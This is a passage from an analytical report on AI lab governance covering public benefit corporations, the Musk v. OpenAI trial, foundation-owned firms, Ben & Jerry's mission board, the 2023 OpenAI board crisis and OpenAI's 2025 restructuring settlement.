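Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter to explain to Ortutay how being a PBC changes directors' duties. Musk offered far more than the Twitter board's advisers thought the company was worth. In Gadinis's view, refusing the offer would therefore have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. Had Twitter been a PBC, they could have weighed the public's interest too.

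Ordinary boards have somewhat more freedom than this suggests. In 2011 a Delaware court let the directors of Airgas, which sold industrial gases, block a hostile cash bid because they believed the company was worth more. But their reason had to concern value for shareholders. A year earlier the same court had struck down a takeover defense at Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, whose controlling shareholders wanted to preserve its community-minded culture. A PBC's directors can give that kind of reason for their decisions.

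The directors can also accept the $160 bid. If they study it, have no conflict of interest and conclude that the gain to shareholders outweighs the harm, the statute protects that decision just as well. Only shareholders are entitled to challenge it, and they stand to make $60 a share. If the directors refuse the bid, shareholders who wanted the money can replace them at a later election, unless someone else controls the board.

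### Listed companies and xAI

Few PBCs have listed their shares, and Ortutay notes that those that listed before Anthropic are all much smaller. They include the glasses seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade, and Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies. Veeva had been an ordinary listed company since 2013 and converted in 2021 with its shareholders' approval. Its conversion shows that public shareholders will accept the form, at least when the company is profitable and they don't expect the change to affect it much.

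These companies are weak evidence of what the form would do at an AI lab. Warby Parker gives away glasses, and Lemonade donates part of its unclaimed premiums to charity. Both practices cost money but also help attract customers. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". For a lab, that might mean withholding its best product for a year while rivals sell theirs.

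xAI gave the status up. Musk set the company up in Nevada in 2023 with the broad aim of a "material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported at the time that Nevada law required a yearly assessment by an outsider and a public report, which is stricter than Delaware's rule. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites state records showing that xAI ended its status in May 2024. It announced a $6 billion funding round the same month, which may be a coincidence.

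Few people seem to have noticed that xAI had dropped its public benefit status. A year later, Fortune (2025) made the same mistake as Altman and still called it a public benefit corporation. By September 2026, after SpaceX had bought it, it was litigating as SpaceXAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. A founder who controls a company can evidently drop public benefit status without much public argument, and Musk did so while suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose.

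### Who enforces a charity's purpose

The state attorney general enforces charity law on behalf of the people a charity serves, who are often too numerous and too vaguely defined to sue. OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two attorneys general because it is chartered in Delaware and headquartered in California, as Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) explains.

| | Delaware PBC | Charity |
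|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty | Balance the public benefit against other interests | Serve the charitable purpose |
| Main enforcer | Shareholders with 2%, or with $2 million at a listed company if that is less | State attorney general |
| Can the intended beneficiaries sue? | No | Usually not |
| Can the owners or directors abandon the purpose? | Yes, by amending the charter | Not freely; existing assets must stay in charitable use |

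An attorney general can demand records and doesn't need to own shares. But attorneys general have many other duties and choose their cases, sometimes with politics in mind. Former OpenAI employees and several charities petitioned the two attorneys general to block the company's restructuring. The officials instead negotiated conditions and let a revised version go ahead.

Donors usually can't enforce the purpose themselves, because the money is no longer theirs. The Carl J. Herzog Foundation paid for scholarships in medical fields at the University of Bridgeport, in Connecticut. After the university closed its nursing school, the foundation sued, alleging that the money had gone into general funds. In 1997 the state's highest court held that the foundation had no right to sue.

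A donor has a better chance of enforcing the purpose of a gift if the gift created a charitable trust, which is a binding obligation to use particular property for a stated charitable purpose. Musk tried to prove that his gifts to OpenAI had created such a trust.

### Musk's case before trial

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. Over the next two years the dispute narrowed to two claims, according to Fortune (2026). Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and of unjust enrichment, which means keeping gains they had no right to. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

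In November 2024 Musk asked the court to stop the restructuring while the case went on. According to a later filing by OpenAI (2026), he pointed out that the attorneys general had not approved it and might never do so. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused his request in March 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as saying that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up". She found the founders' emails suggestive, but there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She still offered an early trial because she thought the possible harm to the public was serious.

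OpenAI then asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, arguing in its *Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that Musk had no right to sue and that there was no trust to enforce. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge refused OpenAI's request in January 2026 because she thought the evidence was unclear and a jury should hear it.

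### The evidence at trial

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes the evidence in detail. In 2015 Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk replied, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical." Weeks later Altman described his plan for a "pure play" nonprofit focused on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. Musk eventually gave $38 million, and his lawyers argued that these exchanges set the conditions for his donations.

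Musk's lawyers also argued that the founders had emptied the charity by moving its staff and intellectual property into the business. Steven Molo, the lead lawyer, compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. He questioned Brockman about an old journal entry. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the entry called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Brockman's stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion. Altman owned more than $1.65 billion of shares in other companies, some of which had since signed large deals with OpenAI.

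OpenAI's lawyers answered that the gifts had no conditions attached. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports their argument that Musk had supported a for-profit arm as a way to raise money, and objected only after the others denied him control and OpenAI succeeded without him. The lawyers also pointed out that the nonprofit now owned a stake worth roughly $200 billion. That helps show that the charity had not ended up poor, but it doesn't answer Musk's claim that he had given money to an open-source nonprofit rather than to the future owner of a quarter of a software company.

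The jury heard little about safety because Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on it, on the grounds that the case concerned a charitable trust rather than the dangers of AI. Even if Musk had won, the public would therefore have learned little about whether OpenAI had become less careful. Gonzalez Rogers also called the trial "a gigantic irony", since Musk was building his own for-profit AI company.

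### Why the main question stayed open

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding as the court's own, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft, and said a brief written ruling would follow.

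Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust. He filed in August 2024, so his claim would be too late if he had known, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI noted that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it had created its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that he recognized the breach only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment. His lawyers said this deal removed the profit caps, although the caps formally disappeared only in 2025. The judge had twice declined to decide the timing dispute herself because it depended on questions of fact.

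The verdict left open whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke it, and whether Musk's own attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should have barred him from winning. Musk called it a ruling on "a calendar technicality". William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defense, called the decision substantive, arguing that Musk had held the claims back to use against a competitor. The jurors rejected Musk's account of when he knew, which was a question of substance, but they did not find that OpenAI had kept its promises.

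Musk said he would appeal. The judge had found substantial evidence for the verdict, and Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that this could make an appeal difficult because the question was one of fact. By 26 May, Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and getting ready for a possible second phase on his antitrust claims, according to Swift (2026) in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*.

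Musk wanted up to $150 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit structure undone. Most donors could not have paid for such a case, and Musk, who could, lost because he sued too late. Time limits are a particular problem for anyone trying to prove mission drift. A donor who sued in 2019 would have struggled to prove a breach, because the business was still small, had capped returns, and was fully controlled by the nonprofit. By the time the change was large enough to make a convincing case, the deadline had passed.

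California's attorney general has ten years to sue over charitable assets, longer than a private donor has, and a donor's late filing doesn't bind the state. But California had already agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, so it is unlikely to ask a court to decide the question the jury never reached.

### Protection for directors or a label

Supporters of the PBC form value the freedom it gives directors. A board that wants to delay a product or refuse a bidder can defend its choice without pretending it will make shareholders richer. Unlike the motto "Don't Be Evil" in Google's 2004 prospectus, a purpose in a PBC's charter has some legal force, even if directors will mostly use it to defend themselves.

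Critics answer that the board of a public benefit corporation can behave like any other. They have a good point that the benefit can be hard to measure. A shareholder can count the glasses Warby Parker gives away, but Anthropic's stated benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI, is also its main business, so directors can sincerely describe almost any new model as progress on both. Kreps worries about an "echo chamber" in Silicon Valley, where people believe their work is good for humanity and may not ask how to measure that.

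Whether adopting the form strengthens a mission also depends on what it replaces. Veeva's directors gained a new duty, while OpenAI's business already had a duty to put the mission first and a limit on investors' returns. Altman did say that it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company", so the form may still have made fundraising harder for OpenAI.

Gadinis expects investors' questions to make Anthropic more open now that it is public, perhaps as effectively as its formal safeguards do. That seems plausible for risks that could hurt the share price, but investors have less reason to ask about harms that would fall on other people.

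The statute lets a company adopt stronger terms than the minimum. The company's charter can require annual public reports and an outside standard for judging them, and can make a failure to balance competing interests count as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages. These terms would give critics much better evidence and directors more reason to care about it. But shareholders would still have to bring the suit, and a court would still accept any informed, disinterested and rational balance. On the present evidence, the form helps a board that already wants to protect the mission but does little to restrain one that doesn't.

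## Foundations and independent boards that can overrule investors

How well a PBC serves its mission therefore depends largely on who chooses its directors. Founders who don't trust investors to choose them can set up a mission guardian that can overrule the investors. Some guardians hold most of the votes or appoint the board. Others can only veto certain decisions, such as how the company uses its brand.

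How rare guardians are depends on the definition. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, count only those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's, because their definition requires outside investors and a mission that clashed sharply with those investors' interests from the start. Under a definition that also allows milder conflicts, northern Europe has had guardians for more than a century.

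### Industrial foundations

An industrial foundation controls a business company and has a charitable purpose, a business purpose or both. The company's founder usually creates the foundation through an irrevocable gift of shares. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) describes how this works in Denmark, where it is most common. The foundation's board normally chooses its own successors. It appoints the company's directors, in cooperation with any outside shareholders, and spends the dividends on causes such as research, education or art.

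Nobody owns a Danish foundation, but a government agency, the Foundation Authority, supervises it. The agency can demand information, must approve changes to the foundation's charter, and can replace a board that breaks the law or the charter, though it rarely does. It can't overrule ordinary business decisions.

In Denmark, foundations control Novo Nordisk, which makes diabetes and weight-loss drugs, and the brewer Carlsberg. Germany has similar companies, including the optics maker Zeiss and the engineering company Bosch. A charitable foundation holds about 94% of Bosch's shares but has no control rights, while a separate trust has 93% of the votes.

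Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, find it striking that so many foundation-owned companies have been highly successful. Economic theory predicts that these companies will do badly, because no owner gets richer when the company is well run, no bidder can take it over, and the foundation's board answers mainly to itself.

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 others, using data from 2003 to 2012.

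| Measure | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of surviving past 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Share of firms alive at age 30 that are gone by age 60 | 30% | 80% |
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Score on an index of long-term behavior, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The 40-year survival figures overstate the advantage of foundation ownership because founders typically hand over a company about 30 years after starting it, so companies that fail young never get the chance to become foundation-owned. Counting only firms that reached age 30 removes this problem, and the gap is still large. But founders probably also prefer to give foundations sound companies, and the study can't rule out that this explains some of the gap. It found no clear difference between foundation-owned and family-owned firms in how often they closed or merged, so some of the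 advantage may come from having a committed owner of any kind.

The difference in long-term behavior is real but very small. Managers left foundation-owned firms less often than they left similar companies, but foundation-owned firms were more likely than family firms to part with managers after losing money. That counts against the idea that a board with no money at stake will tolerate poor management.

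The evidence on profits is more mixed. Among the 300 largest nonfinancial Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, Thomsen found no significant difference in returns or sales growth between foundation-owned companies and others. A later study of all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012 found lower returns and slower growth on average, although the large ones beat other large firms. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, looked beyond Denmark at 296 listed companies between 2001 and 2020. The foundation-owned ones did at least as well as family- and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries.

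Schröder and Thomsen also found that unlisted foundation-owned companies invested more and were more profitable than listed ones, perhaps because outside shareholders push for short-term earnings. They had expected listed companies to do better because outside shareholders would press managers to perform.

Industrial foundations helped pay for much of this research. In *Corrigendum*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed that nine of them, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had funded the project behind the survival study. The methods are standard and the 2018 article states their limits, but the results would be more convincing if researchers without such funding replicated them.

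### A company's independence or a social purpose

A company can last a century without doing much good for anyone outside it. Thomsen writes that industrial foundations combine business with philanthropy but "give priority to the business goal". The Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter fits this description, since its first objective is to provide a stable basis for the companies' commercial and research activities. The others are to support medical research, diabetes care in Danish hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. The foundation can meet all these objectives by keeping control and collecting dividends, and none of them requires Novo Nordisk to turn down a profitable drug.

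There is some evidence that foundation-owned companies also behave better. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports a study of 28 countries in which these companies scored about eight percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. The ratings partly reward companies for having policies and publishing information, and they don't measure loyalty to a founder's purpose. Bosch's independence didn't keep it out of the diesel scandal, in which carmakers used engine software to evade emissions limits. German prosecutors fined it €90 million in 2019 for its part. *Enterprise Foundations* (Thomsen and Kavadis, 2022) notes the recent interest in foundations as a safeguard for a company's purpose but describes the research on them as limited.

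In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its control of Novo Nordisk to overhaul the company's board while the business was in trouble. Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its shares had fallen by more than half since the middle of 2024. The foundation holds about 28% of the company's capital but about 77% of the votes. It wanted to replace more directors than the board would accept, and in October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. The foundation's candidates took over in November. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once run the company, became the company's chair as well.

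This is strong evidence that a foundation can overrule a board, but the foundation was trying to make the company more competitive, which other shareholders also wanted. Those shareholders had better reason to object to the new arrangement, because the same person now leads both the company and the body that supervises it. Thomsen suggests that distance between the two may help a foundation's directors stay loyal to its goals.

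Protecting a company's independence can even conflict with the social purpose. A trust that supports a school for poor children controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company to make the school less dependent on one business. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop them, citing the harm to the town of Hershey, and the trustees turned down an offer of $12.5 billion. The company remained independent, which arguably left the school worse off.

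The Scott Trust, which has owned the British newspaper *The Guardian* since 1936, exists to protect the paper's editorial freedom and has no outside investors. In 2014 it sold its share of a car-advertising business for about £600 million, which helped build an endowment that now covers the paper's losses. A decade later it sold the *Observer*, its Sunday paper, despite a strike by its journalists. So the trust has protected *The Guardian*, the newspaper named in its purpose, more firmly than the rest of the business.

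The outdoor clothing company Patagonia has no outside investors. In 2022 the family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, gave all the voting shares to a purpose trust and the rest to a nonprofit that fights environmental damage. The family still guides both bodies, so nobody yet knows how people the founder didn't choose will run the trust.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben & Jerry's resembles an AI lab more closely than these companies do, because the people responsible for protecting its mission faced an owner that wanted profit. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company in Vermont in 1978, and it became known under them for supporting progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen almost 50% from their peak. Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, bought it in 2000.

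To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual 11-seat board and filled two of the seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

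The contract listed 11 social priorities, which covered sustainability, charity, support for cooperatives, and opposition to growth hormones and genetically modified ingredients. The company's articles described the mission as "progressive" but also "nonpartisan".

For two decades the board and Unilever kept their quarrels private. The board says that in 2008 it stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory, a closure that would have badly hurt the local economy. It also used new flavors to support causes such as climate action.

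The public break came over Israel. The businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream there under license since the 1980s, including in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967. In 2021 the board, under its chair Anuradha Mittal, decided sales in those territories conflicted with the company's values. On 19 July Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live, so leaving the territories meant leaving Israel altogether. The chief executive nevertheless added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", which the directors publicly disowned.

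At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever investments, and New York's fund alone had held $111 million of the company's shares. Zinger sued, Israeli customers filed class actions, and Israel's competition regulator opened an investigation.

The boycott's cost to Unilever is hard to estimate. Fried and Reiter put the fall in its market value at almost $10 billion within a very short time, while Gioino puts it at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the boycott's effect, because Unilever also published disappointing results at about the same time and upset investors in January 2022 with a failed bid for GSK's consumer health business. According to Gioino, the states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings in total, less than 1% of the company's value of about $150 billion at the time.

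The directors had wanted to end Zinger's sales when his license expired. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names, which he could use without the directors' consent.

The directors sued Unilever in July and settled in December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The two sides then argued about which groups qualified. In March 2024 an arbitrator found that Unilever had acted reasonably the first time it withheld consent, and the directors sued again that November. In 2025 Unilever dismissed the subsidiary's chief executive, and Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of punishing him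 for supporting the brand's activism. Unilever also cut off the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, saying that the trustees had resisted an audit. Greenfield quit the company in protest at its loss of independence.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which removed board chair Anuradha Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only Magnum's two appointees on the board. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

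### The case against guardians

Fried and Reiter build a general argument on this history:

1. A social mission is open-ended, so nobody can reward guardians for achieving it.
2. Guardians choose their own successors, and investors can't easily remove them.
3. Investors bear the cost of the guardians' decisions.
4. So guardians may go too far, hurting investors and setting back their own mission.

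Fried and Reiter call this double failure "Ben & Jerry's risk". Critics had mostly worried that guardians would give in to investors and do too little. Fried and Reiter's other example is the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

The first three premises make it plausible that guardians will sometimes cost investors a lot of money. This alone is not a defect, because founders install guardians so that the mission can sometimes come before profit. Showing that guardians also tend to damage the mission requires a further premise, that the people they antagonize control something the mission depends on. This was true at Ben & Jerry's, where Unilever controlled the money and operations and was able to hand over the Israeli business without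 the directors' agreement.

*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) blames the risk of "an unchecked parent corporation" for the trouble at Ben & Jerry's, so the remedy could be to give guardians more power rather than less. The history supports both this view and the nearly opposite one, that guardians need to be more accountable. The directors picked a fight that a more accountable board would probably have avoided, and they lost it because they controlled only part of the business.

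It is also unclear which mission the directors set back. Fried and Reiter judge the directors by the mission as the directors saw it, but also argue that a boycott of Israel was outside the historical mission and hardly nonpartisan. If they are right, the directors had drifted from the historical mission, and Zinger's continued sales did not defeat the mission the contract described. That mission suffered later, when the company's foundation lost its funding and the board lost its independent members. A guardian needs a clear written purpose partly because its members can replace the mission with causes they care about more.

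The sample is very small. Of the three guardians Fried and Reiter count, only those at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI were fully protected from investors, and both had a public crisis. Even if only one in four such arrangements ever had a crisis, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that both of these did. Ben & Jerry's also went 21 years without an open conflict, so someone studying it in 2015 might have called it a success. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians could work well at other companies, even indefinitely, and present their argument as a warning about risk.

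Industrial foundations suggest that letting a board choose its own successors doesn't cause much harm by itself. Most have boards that do this, and outside shareholders can't dismiss the directors. Thomsen reports that companies under such boards performed no worse, and perhaps slightly better, than those whose foundation directors were appointed from outside.

Fried and Reiter answer that at Hershey and Novo Nordisk the guardian also wants the company to make money, because profits pay for the school or the research. This is a good answer, but it narrows their argument. The danger comes mainly from a mission that conflicts with profit, and self-appointed boards make the conflict harder to settle. The answer also means that the good record of industrial foundations is weak evidence of what would happen if a guardian told an AI lab to give up its most profitable product.

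Commentators disagree about which kind of guardian OpenAI now has. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that the OpenAI Foundation has come to resemble the foundations behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, because it can now pay for charity out of the company's profits. Fried and Reiter think its mission could still require giving up a lot of profit. If Eldar and Ørberg are right, investors have less to fear from the foundation, but only because it has less reason to oppose them.

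### Letting investors remove the guardian

Fried and Reiter prefer mission guardians subject to an investor override, which lets a large majority of shareholders remove a guardian or end its powers. Anthropic's trust is subject to one. Fried and Reiter expect the threat of removal to discourage unreasonable decisions. They doubt that investors would use the override when humanity was really in danger, partly because the investors would fear public criticism and government intervention. Fried told Gioino that such guardians can push a company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far".

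An override can work this way only if investors can tell an unreasonable decision from a costly but correct one. Suppose a guardian blocks a product worth $50 billion because it sees a 5% chance that the product will cause a disaster. Even if that estimate is right, the product would probably have been harmless. A rival may sell something similar without trouble, and the guardian will look foolish even though it was right to be cautious. Investors would bear all the lost profit but only a small part of the harm from a disaster. So they are most likely to remove the guardian when the mission costs them the most, which is also when the public most needs protection.

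The effect of an override depends heavily on the majority it requires. If removing the guardian takes two-thirds of the votes, a few large funds might manage it together. If it takes 85% and the founders hold 20%, nobody can remove the guardian without the founders. The override then poses little threat to the mission as long as the founders still believe in it, but it gives other investors little protection.

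Someone other than investors can hold guardians to account. The Danish Foundation Authority can remove a foundation's board for breaking its charter and gains nothing financially by doing so. Fixed terms would also help. A nine-year limit might have been sensible for Ben & Jerry's in 2000, but when Magnum, its owner, imposed one during a dispute in 2025, the limit removed Magnum's main opponents.

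### What the long-lasting cases have in common

Most of the guardians with the longest records have purposes that a successful company helps fulfill. Carlsberg's profits pay for science and Hershey's pay for a school, so the guardian seldom has to choose between the business and the cause. These purposes are also fairly specific. Outsiders can check whether a school is open or a newspaper is still independent much more easily than whether a company has eliminated injustice or benefited humanity.

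The foundations control the whole company, through a majority of the votes or the right to appoint most of the directors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation could replace a board within weeks, while Ben & Jerry's directors needed the cooperation of a chief executive who worked for Unilever.

If a foundation or board abandons its purpose, someone other than the investors can usually step in. In Denmark this is the Foundation Authority, and at Hershey it was the state attorney general. Such supervision is imperfect, but it doesn't depend on people who profit when the foundation or board is weak.

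Finally, most of these companies can grow without constantly finding new investors. They keep more of their own capital and borrow less. Thomsen and colleagues think that foundation ownership suits only companies that can finance much of their expansion from their own earnings. The guardians of these companies may have lasted partly because investors have fewer chances to demand changes to the structure in return for money. Financing growth from earnings is also the condition that a lab racing to build the most powerful AI will find hardest to meet.

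## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its control of the company

OpenAI's nonprofit once had more legal power over its business than most industrial foundations have over theirs, though OpenAI has never been able to finance its growth from earnings. From 2019 until October 2025, a single board governed both the nonprofit and the business. The board chose its own successors, and investors had no vote. In its tax filing for 2024, OpenAI still described each related company as "legally bound to pursue" the nonprofit's mission.

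The board could dismiss the chief executive, block a sale, and decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. This last power was potentially worth a lot of money because Microsoft's license did not cover AGI. OpenAI's 2019 rules let only a minority of directors own stakes in the business, and only those without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The board could not stop employees from resigning, and it did not control the servers, which belonged to Microsoft. Microsoft also had a license to most of OpenAI's existing technology, so researchers who moved there could have continued much the same work.

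### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman (the board's chair) and Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. These three outside members needed Sutskever's vote to form a majority of four.

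On Friday 17 November those four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. In their statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

Investors and executives spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, to replace Murati. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would start an AI lab at Microsoft.

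On Monday most of the staff, 745 of 770 according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Nadella offered to hire all the staff. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

By 22 November the directors had yielded and reinstated Altman as chief executive, though he did not yet rejoin the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director.

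OpenAI then hired a law firm to investigate. In March 2024 the firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI published only a summary, in which the firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than to worries about product safety or the pace of development. This finding complicates the popular account that the board fired Altman for being careless about safety.

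Sworn testimony in Musk's suit supports the directors' complaint about candor. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them, Gioino reports, and Sutskever said in a deposition that he had written them a 52-page memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying". Directors can't oversee safety if they can't believe what their chief executive tells them, so the complaints about candor and safety are harder to separate than OpenAI's summary suggests.

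### A weak structure or a bad decision

Fried told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". They had thought they couldn't trust Altman to lead OpenAI safely, but he still leads it, and several prominent safety researchers have left, though some might have left anyway. The directors who moved against Altman clearly lost most of their influence over him, although D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss him, is still a director.

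The board made mistakes that another board could avoid. The law firm found that it had hurried, had not warned key people, and had given Altman no chance to answer. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He also said he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way. The board gave employees almost no explanation, so they had little reason to take its side.

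If the directors had published Sutskever's evidence and briefed Microsoft a week before firing Altman, fewer employees would probably have threatened to leave. But those who did could still have gone to Microsoft, which had the money, the servers and a license to OpenAI's technology. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was in doubt without Altman. A lab can lose most of what makes it valuable over a weekend if its staff leave, whereas a drug company keeps its factories and patents when a foundation replaces its board, as Novo Nordisk's did in 2025.

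The weak structure therefore probably matters more than the directors' errors. The board had enough formal control to remove Altman in an afternoon, but it needed the staff's consent to keep him out. No court or investor overruled the directors. They yielded because they were about to control an empty company while its former staff worked at Microsoft with no one responsible for protecting the mission, so even directors who cared only about the mission might have done the same.

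A future board would depend less on one supplier of computing. Fortune (2025) reports that in October 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud services, although OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion worth from Microsoft. But the staff have more rival labs to choose from than they did in 2023.

### The settlement of 2025

Less than a year after the crisis, OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) quotes a statement in which Taylor said that any restructuring would ensure the nonprofit continued to "exist and thrive" and received full value for its stake, but he did not promise that it would stay in control. Under the plan OpenAI published in December, the nonprofit would have given up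 control in return for shares and run charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the decision to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. In October both officials let a revised plan go ahead on conditions, which OpenAI accepted in a memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025) and in similar commitments to Delaware.

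The Foundation now controls OpenAI Group through Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and are separate from its ordinary shares. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole financial stake and still choose the board. Aguilar and Bracy both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations.

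| Subject | What the settlement provides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | The Foundation alone appoints them and can remove them | The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares; its right to remove directors is not exclusive |
| Structure | The Foundation must approve a change of mission, a sale of the company, or most new shares that vote on directors | There is an exception for certain shares issued in acquisitions |
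| Safety and security | Company directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money | The rule binds directors, not every manager |
| Releases | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk limits would allow it | The contract behind its approval right is not public |
| State supervision | California gets 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission or weaker Class N rights | Notice is not a veto |

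Outside safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors have only the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, which is to balance shareholders' financial interests with the public benefit and the interests of others the company affects. The old for-profit arm had to put the mission first in all decisions. The settlement therefore preserved the nonprofit's power to appoint directors but narrowed its claim to have the mission come first.

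In other respects the settlement is stronger than ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) law. California can take a dispute to court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law doesn't require of a PBC.

Aguilar and Bracy object that OpenAI Group's charter leaves "safety and security decisions" undefined. California's memorandum partly fills this gap by applying the mission-only rule to every decision the Safety and Security Committee makes in that role. The committee could arguably bring a disputed matter under the rule just by taking it up.

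### What the Safety and Security Committee has done

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the committee in August 2024, while Altman was still a member, according to OpenAI. Altman left the following month. Kolter now chairs the committee. The settlement bars the chair from sitting on OpenAI Group's board but allows him to observe the board's meetings.

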